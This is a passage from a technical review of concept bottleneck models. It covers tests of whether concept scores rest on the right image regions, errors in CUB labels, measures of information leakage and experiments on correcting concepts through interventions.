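- They blacked out the concept's own region and, separately, the region of an unrelated concept.

The strictest test searches for the change elsewhere in the picture that moves a concept's score the most. Raman and colleagues ran it on simple pictures in which each position held a triangle or a square, chosen independently, so one shape gave no clue to another. All the models had perfect label and concept accuracy, yet changes elsewhere in the picture could move a concept's score by at least 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, and by more than 0.9 in the deepest networks. This shows that the score depends on other parts of the picture. It doesn't show that the score would fail in ordinary use, because the changes may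 not resemble anything a camera would record.

Blacking out regions of the image is closer to a practical check. A well-grounded "tail colour" score should change a lot when the tail is hidden and hardly at all when the beak is. On CUB, hiding the named part changed an ordinary CBM's concept scores by 0.113 on average, and hiding an unrelated part changed them by 0.107. In one example, the model still predicted the tail's colour with the tail hidden. On COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, the figures were 0.144 and 0.095, a larger but still modest difference.

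Most of the bird attributes are absent from any one photograph, and hiding a part cannot lower a score that is already near zero, which keeps both averages small. Black patches are also unlike anything in the training data, although Raman and colleagues got similar results when they filled the patches with average values. A stricter test would use only images in which the model predicts that the concept is present.

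In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) avoid the doubts about attribution maps by building a model that calculates each concept score from a single small patch of the image, so the location of the evidence is known exactly. When they trained it on the usual CUB labels, it still scored body, wing and tail concepts from patches showing the head, so the restriction to small patches made the wrong grounding easy to see but did not prevent it.

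### When the answer key is wrong

The usual CUB labels describe the species rather than the photograph, so the head is a sensible place to look. The original dataset had one person label each image. To reduce noise, Koh and colleagues (2020) replaced these labels with a majority vote within each species, so every photograph of a species has the same 112 concept values. A bird sitting in tall grass is labelled with its leg colour even if its legs are hidden.

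Saralajew and colleagues found that the two sets of labels agree on only about 82% of image–concept pairs. Agreement rose only to about 84% among the pairs where the original annotator was most certain, so annotators' uncertainty explains little of the gap. Some labels differ because the part is hidden, and others because the vote erases real differences, such as those between males and females. In other cases, the original annotator made a mistake, such as labelling the tail in a photograph that shows only the head.

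On CUB, a model could therefore reach 100% concept accuracy by recognising the species and looking up its attributes in a table, without examining a single attribute in the image. A model that reported only what each photograph shows would score much lower, around 82% if the original annotators were right. The concept error of about 3% in Koh and colleagues' bird models thus doesn't prove that their concepts are well grounded. Saralajew and colleagues argue that accuracy far above 82% is possible only by predicting attributes that are typical of the species but not visible in the image. The exact threshold is uncertain because the original labels also contain errors.

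Other datasets share the problem, including Animals with Attributes 2, which has 37,322 images of 50 kinds of animals. All images of the same kind of animal have the same attributes, according to *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026). The knee X-rays in Koh and colleagues' other task have their concepts labelled image by image, so a table of typical values would not give a perfect score there. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* cites this difference in objecting to the pessimistic findings on birds, arguing that without tests on data labelled this way, people may wrongly conclude that CBMs cannot learn concepts from the right evidence. The objection is fair, but the findings about the bird models still hold.

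Developers who cannot afford human labels often get labels from vision-language models, which are trained on images and text and can judge whether a described concept appears in a picture. Debole and colleagues compared the labels from three such models with human ones. Grounding DINO was best on bird photographs, with an average precision of 0.97 and recall of 0.90. LLaVA was best on photographs of celebrities, with 0.69 and 0.67. No model did well on the computer-generated objects, where CLIP had 0.32 and 0.30 and Grounding DINO's precision fell to 0.18. The concepts there were plain colours and shapes, so Debole and colleagues suspect that the artificial images were too unlike the models' training data. They expect larger models to label better, so these figures don't show how well the best models of late 2026 would do. But Grounding DINO's success on bird photographs did not carry over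 to the computer-generated objects, so developers have to check a labelling model on the kind of images they want it to label.

Wrong labels can make a test score too high or too low. If the same vision-language model supplies both the training labels and the test labels, a CBM that copies its mistakes is marked correct for them. If the label errors are unrelated to the CBM's own, even a low error rate can give a good detector a poor score. Suppose 200 of 10,000 frames show a pedestrian, and a labelling model finds all 200 but also wrongly marks 2% of the other frames. The labels then contain 196 false positives alongside the 200 true ones, so a perfect detector would have a measured recall of about 51%.

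A trustworthy test therefore needs at least a sample that people have labelled by looking at each image, with "not visible" as a possible answer. The original CUB annotators had this option. Images labelled "not visible" can also reveal wrongly grounded concepts. If a model confidently predicts the leg colour of a bird whose legs are hidden behind a branch, it must be basing the prediction on something other than the legs.

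## Measuring what a concept score carries beyond its concept

Detecting leakage requires comparing the information in a concept score with the information in the true concept value. Comparing the displayed concepts with the truth cannot detect it, because leakage occurs in the scores behind them.

### Two forms of leakage

The mutual information I(A; B) of two quantities A and B is the average amount by which learning one reduces uncertainty about the other. It is zero if A and B are independent, and one bit if B is a fair coin toss and A determines its outcome.

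Write C for the true value of a concept, Ĉ for the model's score and Y for the label. Espinosa Zarlenga distinguishes two forms of leakage:

- Task leakage means that the score tells more about the label than the true concept does: I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y).
- Interconcept leakage means that the score for one concept tells more about another concept than the first concept's true value does: I(Ĉ₁; C₂) > I(C₁; C₂).

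A "red light" score should help predict "stop", because red lights make cars stop. Only predictive information beyond what the concept itself provides counts as leakage here. Almudévar and colleagues use a wider definition that covers any information outside the concept set, such as the colour of the background. The measures below count such information only if it helps predict the label or another concept.

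### A model with four scores

Suppose a concept C and a label Y are independent fair coins, and the extractor outputs one of four scores:

| True concept C | Label Y | Score Ĉ | Displayed concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | absent |
| 0 | 1 | 0.3 | absent |
| 1 | 0 | 0.7 | present |
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | present |

With a threshold of 0.5, concept accuracy is 100%. The AUC is also perfect, since every image with the concept scores higher than every image without it. But the score also reveals the label. A task predictor that answers 1 for scores of 0.3 and 0.9, and 0 for the other two, is always right, whereas a predictor given only the true concept would be right half the time. I(C; Y) is 0 bits and I(Ĉ; Y) is 1 bit. Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 removes all the leakage. If Y were a second concept instead of the label, the same scores would be an example of interconcept leakage.

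A simpler task predictor with a single cut-off could not use all of this information. The labels alternate along the scale, so it would get at most 75% right. Mutual information therefore measures the information available in a score, which can be more than a particular model uses.

### Early demonstrations

Mahinpei and colleagues, whose digit experiment showed leakage under sequential training, also tested what happens when a concept is missing. They drew three independent numbers and defined a concept for each that was true if the number was positive. The label was 1 if at least two were positive. They then trained a joint model with only the first two concepts.

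The true values of two concepts determine the label when they agree, which is half the time. Otherwise the label depends on the third number, so the best possible accuracy is 75% (the paper gives 83%, which is too high). The best possible AUC is 0.875. The joint model reached an AUC of 0.999, and its accuracy was above 90% unless the concept loss had a large weight. Each of its two scores also predicted the missing concept with an AUC of about 0.75, while a score limited to its own concept would get 0.5. A model trained with all three concepts also had interconcept leakage, with AUCs of about 0.65 for the wrong concepts, so missing concepts made the leakage worse but were not its only cause.

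Mahinpei and colleagues also replaced meaningful concepts with random ones. Each random concept recorded which side of an arbitrary boundary an image of a digit fell on, and the task was to tell even digits from odd ones. With one random concept, accuracy was 59% using soft scores and 56% using hard values. With 100, it rose to 92% and 78%. The hard values carried less information than the soft scores, but still far more than one would expect from meaningless concepts.

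The hard values in this experiment appear to be the true ones. If so, the 78% is not leakage under the definitions above, because the true values contain the information. Hard predictions can still leak through their errors. Suppose a concept is independent of the label and the extractor reports it correctly 90% of the time, but every error makes the reported value match the label. The reported value then matches the label 60% of the time instead of 50%. That is only 0.03 bits per concept, but a majority vote over 21 independent concepts of this kind would predict the label with about 83% accuracy.

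A task predictor trained only on true concept values cannot learn from such errors. Models with hard concept values and independent training are therefore the usual leak-free standard for testing a leakage measure.

### Comparing each score with its true concept

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, turned the two forms of leakage into scores between 0 and 1. The concepts-task leakage score (CTL) for one concept is

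CTL = max(0, [I(Ĉ; Y) − I(C; Y)] / H(Y)).

H(Y) is the entropy of the label, or its total uncertainty in bits. In the four-score model, CTL is (1 − 0)/1 = 1, the maximum. If the score carries less information about the label than the true concept does, CTL is set to zero, because this indicates poor detection rather than leakage. A model's CTL is the average over its concepts.

The interconcept leakage score (ICL) for two concepts is

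ICL = max(0, I(Ĉ₁; Ĉ₂)/√(H(Ĉ₁)H(Ĉ₂)) − I(C₁; C₂)/√(H(C₁)H(C₂))).

ICL compares the two scores with each other, not one score with the other concept's true value, so it can be high even when neither score reveals anything about the other concept. Suppose two independent concepts both have scores like those in the four-score model, so that each score reveals its own concept and the label. The scores then share one bit, the label, and ICL is 0.5. This may partly explain why *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues, 2026) found a strong correlation between CTL and ICL in a model that classifies news articles from text and images. The paper also found more task leakage in poorly detected concepts. However, its reference values for the concepts came from other AI models, so errors in those values could affect both measurements.

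Mutual information has to be estimated from a sample. Parisini and colleagues use a nearest-neighbour method, which gives a high estimate if examples with nearly the same score usually have the same label. Moreau and colleagues instead fit smooth curves to the distribution of scores for each label, which also lets them penalise leakage during training.

Either estimate can be poor when there are many labels and few examples. The test set that Parisini and colleagues used for the CUB bird photographs has only about 29 images for each of the 200 species. Setting negative values to zero also biases the scores upward, because errors in the two directions no longer cancel out, so a leak-free model can score slightly above zero. Parisini and colleagues therefore compare models rather than set a threshold for acceptable leakage. They conclude that one model leaks more than another if one of its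 two scores is clearly higher and the other is either clearly higher or about the same. If one score is higher and the other is lower, the comparison is undecided.

### How well these scores predict behaviour

Parisini and colleagues tested the scores on pairs of models that looked alike on ordinary measures. In one pair, trained on pictures of simple 3D shapes, both models had perfect concept and label accuracy. When the researchers set every concept to its true value, one model reached the best label accuracy possible with those values, while the other fell short by 67 percentage points. CTL and ICL were both higher for the model that fell short, and both were close to zero for the leak-free standard models.

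They then trained many models on eight datasets and measured how closely each score tracked this shortfall. A correlation of 1 would be perfect:

| Dataset | CTL | ICL | Oracle Impurity Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six synthetic datasets | 0.54 to 0.84 | 0.48 to 0.86 | 0.27 to 0.82 |
| CUB bird photographs | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| HAM10K skin lesions | 0.49 | 0.41 | −0.06 |

CTL did best overall, but its correlation of 0.49 accounts for only about a quarter of the variation between the skin-lesion models. The models also differed mainly in the weight of the concept loss and the type of score, so the results are weaker evidence of how CTL would rank models that differ in other ways.

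The Oracle Impurity Score in the last column is an older measure. Computing it involves training a small neural network for each pair of concepts to predict one concept's true value from the other's score. Parisini and colleagues found that it varied widely across repeated runs on the same model and was well above zero even for leak-free models. A related measure, the Niche Impurity Score, tended to be lower for models with more leakage. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) still relies on both scores for its claim to reduce leakage, so that claim needs support from another measure.

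CTL and ICL can mislead when applied to the wrong part of a model. Concept embedding models display a probability for each concept but pass a vector of many numbers to the task predictor. Parisini and colleagues found that stronger concept training reduced leakage in the displayed probabilities but increased the information the vectors held about other concepts. Measuring only the probabilities would have made these models look better than they were. Applying the formulas directly to the vectors is also invalid, because it means subtracting a mutual information estimate for a single value from one for a vector, and the bias of these estimates depends on the number of dimensions.

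A low leakage score also means little if the model does not predict the label from the concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) tested an energy-based design that predicts the label from the image until someone intervenes on a concept. Such a model's concept scores could be free of leakage and still not explain its answer.

### Comparing with all the true concepts at once

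CTL examines one concept at a time, so it counts information that another concept on the list already supplies. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, instead ask how much the scores add for someone who already knows all the true concepts:

I(Y; Ĉ | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | Ĉ, C).

Here Ĉ stands for all the scores and C for all the true values. The first term is the uncertainty about the label given the true concepts, and the second is the uncertainty given both the true concepts and the scores. To estimate them, Makonnen and colleagues train one classifier on the true concepts and another on the true concepts and the scores together. The leakage is the first classifier's average prediction loss minus the second's. In the four-score model, it is 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

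Makonnen and colleagues tested the measure only on synthetic data, in which they could control the leakage. The estimates generally fell when the true leakage fell, but they depended on the type of classifier. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, was the most reliable. Random forests often gave negative estimates, even though an amount of information can't be negative, and in noisy data their estimates hardly responded to changes in leakage. A poor first classifier makes leakage look too high because it leaves some of the information in the true concepts unused, while a poor second classifier makes leakage look too low.

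A simpler test requires only label accuracy. Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, define leakage as how much a model's label accuracy exceeds the best accuracy possible from the true concepts. They applied this to photographs of ten types of clothing and accessories, with eight concepts such as "tops" and "shoes". T-shirts, pullovers and shirts have the same true concepts, so the concepts alone can't distinguish them. The best accuracy possible from the true concepts was 60%, but an ordinary CBM reached 91%, so at least 31 percentage points must have come from other information.

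Accuracy above the limit is convincing evidence of leakage if the limit is correct. Kalampalikis and colleagues estimated the limit with a linear classifier, which could set it too low on a task with more complicated rules. Accuracy can also exceed the limit without any leakage into the concept scores if the model has a residual channel, which passes unnamed information from the input to the task predictor alongside the concepts.

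A negative result is much weaker evidence, because recognition errors can lower accuracy by more than leakage raises it. And if the concept set is complete, the true concepts already allow 100% accuracy, so no model can exceed the limit. The measure by Makonnen and colleagues cannot detect leakage in this case either, because the true concepts leave no uncertainty about the label for the scores to reduce. Neither measure can therefore find leakage on CUB, where the usual concept labels determine the species.

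The table below applies the three measures to examples from this section and to the driving task. We assume that red lights and pedestrians are independent and that each appears in half of the scenes.

| Model | Average CTL | Information beyond all true concepts | Accuracy above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-score model | 1 | 1 bit | 50 points |
| Four-score model, rounded | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Driving model with merged hazards | 0.31 | 0 | 0 |
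| Driving model with swapped hazards | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only CTL detects the merged hazards, where "red light" has come to mean "stop". None of the measures detects the swapped hazards. Each swapped concept is exactly as informative about the label as the correct one would be, so CTL is zero even though both concepts are wrong. ICL is also zero, because the two scores remain independent. The definition of interconcept leakage covers this case, since the "red light" score reveals whether there is a pedestrian, but ICL does not test for it directly. The displayed concepts therefore still need to be compared with the truth, even when leakage scores are low.

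### Training on shuffled concept labels

Another test randomly reassigns the concept labels among the images and retrains the model. The labels then contain no information about the image or the answer, so a model that relied on the meaning of its concepts should do no better than chance. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports this test on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. A CBM with hard values fell to 1% accuracy, which is chance. The label-free CBM, which uses continuous scores, reached 65% with shuffled labels, about the same as with the correct ones.

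For this test, the researchers had to switch off a filter in the label-free CBM that would have removed every shuffled concept. The result still shows that the model can classify images well through concept scores with meaningless names. It doesn't show how much of the accuracy comes from leakage when the names are right, because the test uses a retrained model.

Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. Since nothing in an image predicts a shuffled label, an extractor learns to give nearly the same output for every image, and rounded versions of those outputs carry little information. A hard model could therefore pass this test and still leak information through its errors when trained on the correct labels.

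### What causes leakage

Parisini and colleagues used CTL and ICL to test four possible causes.

The first is too little weight on the concept loss. Leakage fell as the weight increased but levelled off above zero. At very high weights, some models failed to learn the task, and in some cases leakage rose again.

Leakage also increased when the scores could express more than the concepts required. For yes-or-no concepts, models that passed on unbounded scores leaked more than those that passed on probabilities. Mahinpei and colleagues had seen a similar effect on a synthetic task, where label accuracy was 74.5% with the true concepts, 89.5% with scores limited to the range from 0 to 1, and 95.9% with unbounded scores.

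Incomplete concept sets also caused leakage. Removing concepts increased it in 14 of 15 comparisons. When the concept loss had a low weight, label accuracy hardly changed, because the remaining scores carried the missing information. Espinosa Zarlenga considers incomplete sets normal in practice, so developers should expect some leakage. Whether it does harm depends partly on how the model responds to interventions.

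The fourth cause is a task predictor too simple for the rule it has to learn. For example, a weighted sum of two yes-or-no values cannot compute XOR, so joint training pushes the extractor to distort the scores until a weighted sum works. In seven of nine comparisons, Parisini and colleagues found more leakage when the rule was too complicated for the predictor.

Another cause, according to Kalampalikis and colleagues, is that CBMs usually let every concept influence every class. In their clothing task, one version of their model that allowed this reached 90% accuracy. When they restricted each class to its relevant concepts, accuracy fell to 57%, just below the 60% limit. The accuracy above that limit had therefore depended on information in the scores of irrelevant concepts.

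An incomplete concept set and an overly simple task predictor can produce the same leakage scores, but they need different remedies. To tell them apart, Parisini and colleagues recommend training several classifiers on the true concept values, starting with a weighted sum and then trying more flexible ones. If a flexible classifier predicts the label well but the weighted sum does not, the task predictor is too simple. If even the most flexible classifier does poorly, the concepts are insufficient for the task, and giving more weight to the concept loss will generally not prevent leakage.

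## Testing interventions on wrongly grounded concepts

An intervention can turn a correct answer into a wrong one even when the person enters the true value. Suppose a pedestrian is crossing the road and there is no red light. The merged extractor, which Marconato and colleagues use to introduce reasoning shortcuts, reports every hazard as a red light. It therefore outputs "red light, no pedestrian", and the car correctly stops. Both displayed concepts are wrong, so a user could correct either one or both:

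| Concepts the user corrects | Values after the correction | Action under the given rule | Action with a learned predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | red light, no pedestrian | stop | stop |
| Red light only | no red light, no pedestrian | go (wrong) | go (wrong) |
| Pedestrian only | red light, pedestrian | stop | stop |
| Both | no red light, pedestrian | stop | go (wrong) |

The given rule stops the car for a red light or a pedestrian. If the user only removes the false red light, the car has no reason to stop and drives towards the pedestrian. If the user only adds the pedestrian, the car has two reasons to stop, so its action stays the same. If the user corrects both concepts, the car stops because of the pedestrian.

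The last column assumes a task predictor that learned from this extractor's outputs. "Pedestrian" was always off during training, so it added nothing to the predictor's weighted sum. The training labels therefore did not influence its weight, and the usual penalty on large weights shrank it to zero. The predictor learned to stop exactly when "red light" is on, which is correct for every training image. After the user corrects both concepts, their values describe the scene correctly, but the car still does not stop.

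True concepts can produce a wrong answer because the predictor was trained on the extractor's outputs, which never included "no red light, pedestrian". Likewise, if a model for the odd-sum task of Bortolotti and colleagues outputs every digit as 0 or 1, a user who corrects a 1 to a 7 gives the predictor a value it never received in training.

If the rules are given and correct, and the concept set is complete, replacing every concept with its true value always produces the right label. An intervention can then do harm only if it is partial, correcting some concepts and leaving the others as predicted. But a user in a hurry would probably intervene this way, since they may notice the false red light on the screen and correct nothing else.

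### The intervention curve

The standard test needs images with known concept values. An evaluator replaces one predicted concept with its true value on every image, recomputes the labels and records label accuracy, then repeats this with two concepts, three, and so on until every concept has its true value. Plotting label accuracy against the number of replaced concepts gives an intervention curve. If the curve falls below its starting point, the drop is the intervention harm, meaning the rise in expected label error after concepts are set to their true values.

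The table shows the test's results on the 1,000 driving frames from the earlier confusion matrix, as label accuracy after each possible correction. Of these frames, 600 have no hazard, 300 have only a red light, 80 have only a pedestrian and 20 have both.

| Model | No correction | Red light only | Pedestrian only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merged hazards, given rule | 100% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
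| Merged hazards, learned predictor | 100% | 92% | 100% | 92% |
| Swapped hazards, given rule | 100% | 92% | 70% | 100% |

With the given rule, accuracy returns to 100% once both concepts are set to their true values, whatever the extractor has learned. The model then no longer uses the extractor's output, so the end of the curve tests only the task predictor. Wrong grounding shows up in the middle of the curve, where the model uses a mix of true and predicted values.

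An intervention test can also miss a wrongly grounded concept. If the evaluator corrects "pedestrian" first and "red light" second, the model with merged hazards and the given rule scores 100% at every step. An evaluator should therefore correct each concept on its own as well as in growing groups.

Averages over all images can hide the harm too. In the first row, the entire loss comes from the 80 frames with only a pedestrian, where accuracy falls from 100% to 0%. If such scenes made up one frame in a thousand, overall accuracy would drop by 0.1 points. Separate curves for each kind of scene would show the drop.

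### Gains on knee X-rays and birds

Koh and colleagues ran this test in 2020 on their arthritis and bird models, using the dataset's labels in place of a human corrector. For arthritis, graded from 0 to 3, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the root-mean-square error (roughly, the typical distance from the true grade) from above 0.4 to about 0.3. They chose a single order of correction in advance, using separate validation images.

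The training method affected the gain from corrections. Without corrections, the independently trained model had the highest error of the three, at 0.435 compared with 0.418 for sequential and joint training. With all ten concepts corrected, it had the lowest. Its task predictor had been trained on true concept values, which are what an intervention supplies, whereas the other two models' predictors had not. This mismatch between training and intervention inputs is a milder form of the problem in the pedestrian example.

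Joint training could also make interventions harmful. When Koh and colleagues trained a model on the X-rays with a concept loss weight of only 0.01, the learned concepts diverged from the true ones, and replacing them with the true values slightly increased the error.

Corrections also helped less when the task predictor was a simple weighted sum than when it was a small neural network, although the two had similar label and concept accuracy beforehand. Koh and colleagues could not explain this difference. They concluded that label and concept accuracy are not enough to predict how well interventions will work, so developers have to test interventions directly.

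On the bird photographs, the sequential and joint predictors received unbounded scores, so no fixed value represented "present". Koh and colleagues therefore set a present concept to the 95th percentile of its training scores and an absent one to the 5th. Corrections again improved accuracy substantially, but only once they covered several groups of related concepts, such as the group of all wing colours. The independent model again improved the most.

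They suspected that the arbitrary percentiles partly caused the smaller gains under the other two methods. A joint model that passed on probabilities instead responded better to corrections, but its error without corrections was higher, at 22.4% rather than 19.9%.

Koh and colleagues call the bird results optimistic because the simulated corrector makes no mistakes and gives all birds of a species the same attributes. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shin, Jo and colleagues, 2023) shows how giving a whole species the same attributes can lead to errors when someone later enters a bird's true attributes. Most black terns in the photographs have black underparts, but some have white ones. A model trained with every black tern labelled as having black underparts may rely on that label to identify the species, so entering the true colour for a white-bellied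 tern can make the answer wrong.

### Choosing which concepts to correct

Correcting all 112 bird concepts by hand would take longer than most users could afford. Shin and colleagues compared several ways of choosing where to start:

- Random choice served as the baseline.
- Uncertainty puts the concepts with predicted probabilities closest to 0.5 first.
- Contribution multiplies each concept's predicted value by how strongly the label scores respond to it.
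- Expected change estimates how much the label probabilities would move if someone entered the true value, weighting "present" and "absent" by their predicted probabilities.

On the bird data, halving the label error took 43 corrections in random order but only 12 when the most uncertain concepts came first. When the corrector handled related concepts together, it took 11 of the 28 groups in random order and 7 with the most uncertain first. On SkinCon, a dataset of skin disease images, choosing concepts by expected change worked best, but its advantage over random choice was smaller.

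Correcting concepts in a good order cannot make up for information that the concepts lack. When every concept was corrected, label error fell to zero on the bird dataset but stayed at about 29% on SkinCon. Shin and colleagues reproduced this pattern in synthetic data by hiding half of the concepts needed for the label, which left an error of about 13% after full correction. On SkinCon, corrections increased the error of sequentially and jointly trained models in every order tested, possibly because of leakage.

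These methods are designed to find ordinary recognition errors, and they can fail when concepts are wrongly grounded. Suppose the merged extractor is completely certain of "red light, no pedestrian". Uncertainty and expected change are then zero for both concepts, so neither method would flag them. Contribution is zero for "pedestrian", because its predicted value is zero, and positive for "red light". A user who chooses concepts by contribution would correct "red light" first and send the car towards the pedestrian.

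Interventions can also fail because of how people enter missing information. In some experiments, researchers set a concept to "absent" when the relevant part of the bird was not visible. Shin and colleagues tried this on images for which the model had already predicted every concept correctly. The interventions should have changed nothing, but the label error rose to more than seven times its original level. A black tern with hidden wings still belongs to a species with black wings, so entering "not black" points the model to another species. An intervention tool therefore needs a "cannot tell" option that leaves the prediction unchanged.

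### Entering wrong values

A rising curve is easier to interpret alongside a test with deliberately false corrections. If the answer depends on the concepts, false values should make it worse. If neither true nor false values change it much, the model probably gets its answer some other way, such as through a residual channel.

In *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, Huang, Lai and Yue (2026) ran both tests on photographs of birds, animals and celebrities. They compared an ordinary CBM, a concept embedding model, and a CBM trained with an extra term that encourages internal features to form separate groups. On the birds, the concept embedding model and the CBM with the extra term had almost the same label accuracy, 68.8% and 68.7%, but the concept embedding model gained less from true values and lost less from false ones. The results on the other two datasets were similar.

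Each curve comes from a single training run, so small differences may be due to chance. Huang and colleagues also say their result measures responsiveness, not leakage.

A strong response shows that the concept values affect the answer, but it doesn't prove that the grounding is right. If an evaluator enters the opposite of the truth for both driving concepts, accuracy on the 1,000 frames falls to 38% with the correct rule. With the predictor that ignores pedestrians, it falls to 8%, because every frame except the 80 with only a pedestrian now gets the wrong action. The faulty predictor responds more strongly than the correct one. A weak response is still a reason to suspect that the model bypasses its concepts.

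### Shuffling the concept names

Corrections might also help for reasons unrelated to what the concepts mean. To check this, an evaluator can shuffle the names so that, for example, the true value of "striped fur" replaces the score for "a wooden handle". If the gain comes from the match between names and scores, shuffling should remove it.

Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, used this control on a model that gives concept scores to both images and class names. The model picks the class whose scores best match the image's. In their main test, they added a fixed amount to the image's score for every concept labelled as present, rather than replacing the scores, and left the other concepts' scores unchanged. The shuffled version kept the same number of present concepts in each image.

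| Change to the image's concept scores | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on birds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.74% | 76.46% |
| Small addition, correct names | 87.06% | 83.16% |
| Small addition, shuffled names | 81.08% | 53.54% |
| Addition four times as large, correct names | 77.26% | 71.74% |
| Full replacement with 0 or 1 | 49.41% | 58.64% |

The small addition corrected 41% of the errors on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and made 2.7% of the correct answers wrong. Shuffling removed the gain on both datasets, so the gain depended on which score received which label.

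However, the labels may have revealed the image's class as well as its contents. Shi and colleagues obtained them from an object detector, which they used to check only for concepts associated with the true class, so the list of present concepts contains information about that class. In a separate check on ImageNet, they removed every concept outside the true class's list and made no other correction. Accuracy rose from 81.91% to 86.46%, almost as much as in the main test. The shuffling control removes this class information along with the concepts' meanings, so it cannot separate their effects. A stricter control would shuffle values only among the concepts on the true class's list.

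Full replacement, which is what "intervention" usually means, did serious harm. Shi and colleagues point out that it discards the strength of each score and treats everything the detector missed as absent. A user who corrects this model by entering yes-or-no values should not expect the gains from the small addition, though the result doesn't prove that the concepts are meaningless.

### Perfect, expert and language-model corrections

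Failed interventions are hard to diagnose on real datasets because the labels contain errors and the true rule is often unknown. Skirzyński and colleagues therefore built a benchmark from pictures of fictional robots. A known rule assigns each robot to one of two types based on physical features, such as the shape of its head or whether it has knees.

They corrected a CBM's concepts with values from three sources: the true labels, a simulated expert that was 80% accurate on each concept, and a language model given the picture. They intervened only on robots where a correction seemed likely enough to change the answer. The table gives accuracy over all robots for a CBM with the seven concepts used in the rule.

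| Concepts corrected per selected robot | True values | Simulated expert | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 84.5% | 84.5% |
| Up to one | 91.8% | 88.6% | 83.9% |
| Up to three | 91.8% | 86.6% | 83.5% |
| All seven | 92.0% | 86.0% | 83.6% |

An ordinary neural network without concepts reached 88%. Correcting one well-chosen concept with its true value was enough to beat that. The simulated expert helped most when correcting only one concept, because every further answer had a one-in-five chance of replacing a correct value with a wrong one. If those errors are independent, the chance of getting all seven concepts right is 21%. Curves based on true values can therefore overstate what a fallible person would achieve and hide the point at which more corrections become harmful.

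The language model was also right about 80% of the time on average, but it made the CBM slightly worse. Across this concept set and another that annotators might have listed, it recovered 11% of the gain from perfect corrections, compared with 42% for the expert. Its mistakes were concentrated on whether the robot had knees, which it got right only half the time. This was also the concept that most often needed correcting, since the CBM's own detector did no better than chance. When Skirzyński and colleagues swapped only the two sources' answers about knees, one correction per robot gave 88.5% with the language model and 84.0% with the expert, reversing their order.

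The language model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model from 2025, so the figures are weak evidence about newer models. But average accuracy would be a poor measure of any corrector, human or machine, that makes its errors on the concepts that matter most.

The benchmark also reproduced the problem of a predictor that gives a concept no weight. Skirzyński and colleagues imposed the plausible but false assumption that knees could not count against one of the types, which reduced that concept's weight to zero. This made the CBM more accurate before interventions, because it no longer relied on a detector that did no better than chance. But correcting every concept then raised accuracy by only 1 to 2 points, compared with about 8 for the unconstrained model.

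Missing concepts also limited the gain. In the version with annotators' concepts, the list included only the six foot shapes seen in training. 40% of the test robots had feet of other shapes, so the correct value for every foot concept was "absent". With every concept corrected, the CBM classified 77% of these robots correctly and 92% of the rest.

Some designs respond poorly to corrections even when the right concept is available. A probabilistic CBM replaces a corrected concept with a learned vector for "present" or "absent". If its detector cannot recognise the concept, training makes the two vectors almost identical, so the user's choice between them has little effect. In a test where 87.5% of the robots were of one type, this model assigned every robot to that type, and correcting one concept per robot to its true value left accuracy at 87.5%.

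In a second benchmark, models check Sudoku boards through 27 concepts, such as "row 5 contains every digit once", and defer uncertain cases to a person. A board is valid exactly when all 27 are true, so the concepts fully determine the answer. Yet for three of the four designs, 38% to 49% of the deferred boards remained too uncertain to decide after a person had verified every concept. In these designs, the task predictor still gave uncertain outputs for boards that broke only a few rules.

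Skirzyński and colleagues also separated the effect of the entered value from the effect of the editing procedure by entering the answers that the model already displayed, rounded to "present" or "absent". For a CBM with the correct robot concepts, entering these rounded answers changed nothing, while entering true values raised accuracy by 25 points on the robots they intervened on. For a CBM whose concepts came from a language model, both kinds of edit lowered accuracy by 7.8 points, because rounding removed leaked information that the model relied on.

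### Failure signs and likely causes

The same drop in accuracy can have several causes, and each calls for a different follow-up test.

| Sign | Likely causes | Follow-up test |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy falls after some corrections but recovers when all concepts are true | Wrong grounding with a sound task predictor | Compare the displayed concepts with the truth in the scenes where accuracy fell |
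| Accuracy is still below its starting point when all concepts are true | A predictor fitted to wrongly grounded concepts, or leakage | Enter the model's own displayed values; a similar drop points to leakage or the editing method |
| True corrections change almost nothing | The predictor ignores the concept, or the model bypasses it | Enter false values and inspect the concept's weight |
| Accuracy rises but levels off well below 100% | Missing concepts, or a predictor too simple for the rule | Train a more flexible classifier on the true concepts |
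| Error rises although the displayed concepts were already correct | "Not visible" entered as "absent", or an unsuitable replacement value | Leave unknown concepts alone and try another editing method |
| True values help but a person's or language model's answers do not | The corrector errs on influential concepts | Measure the corrector's accuracy on each concept |
| The gain survives shuffled names | The gain does not depend on what the concepts mean | Check whether the edit helps regardless of which concepts it changes |

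## Interventions when concept scores carry hidden information

An intervention can also do harm when the displayed concept was right all along. The four-score model, used earlier to illustrate leakage, is the simplest case. Its scores show the concept correctly but also reveal the unrelated label, so its answers are always right. Suppose a user now enters the true concept value for every image, and the predictor treats 0 like 0.1 and 1 like 0.9:

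| True concept | Label | Score | Answer before | Entered value | Answer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 0 (wrong) |
| 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 1 | 1 (wrong) |
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

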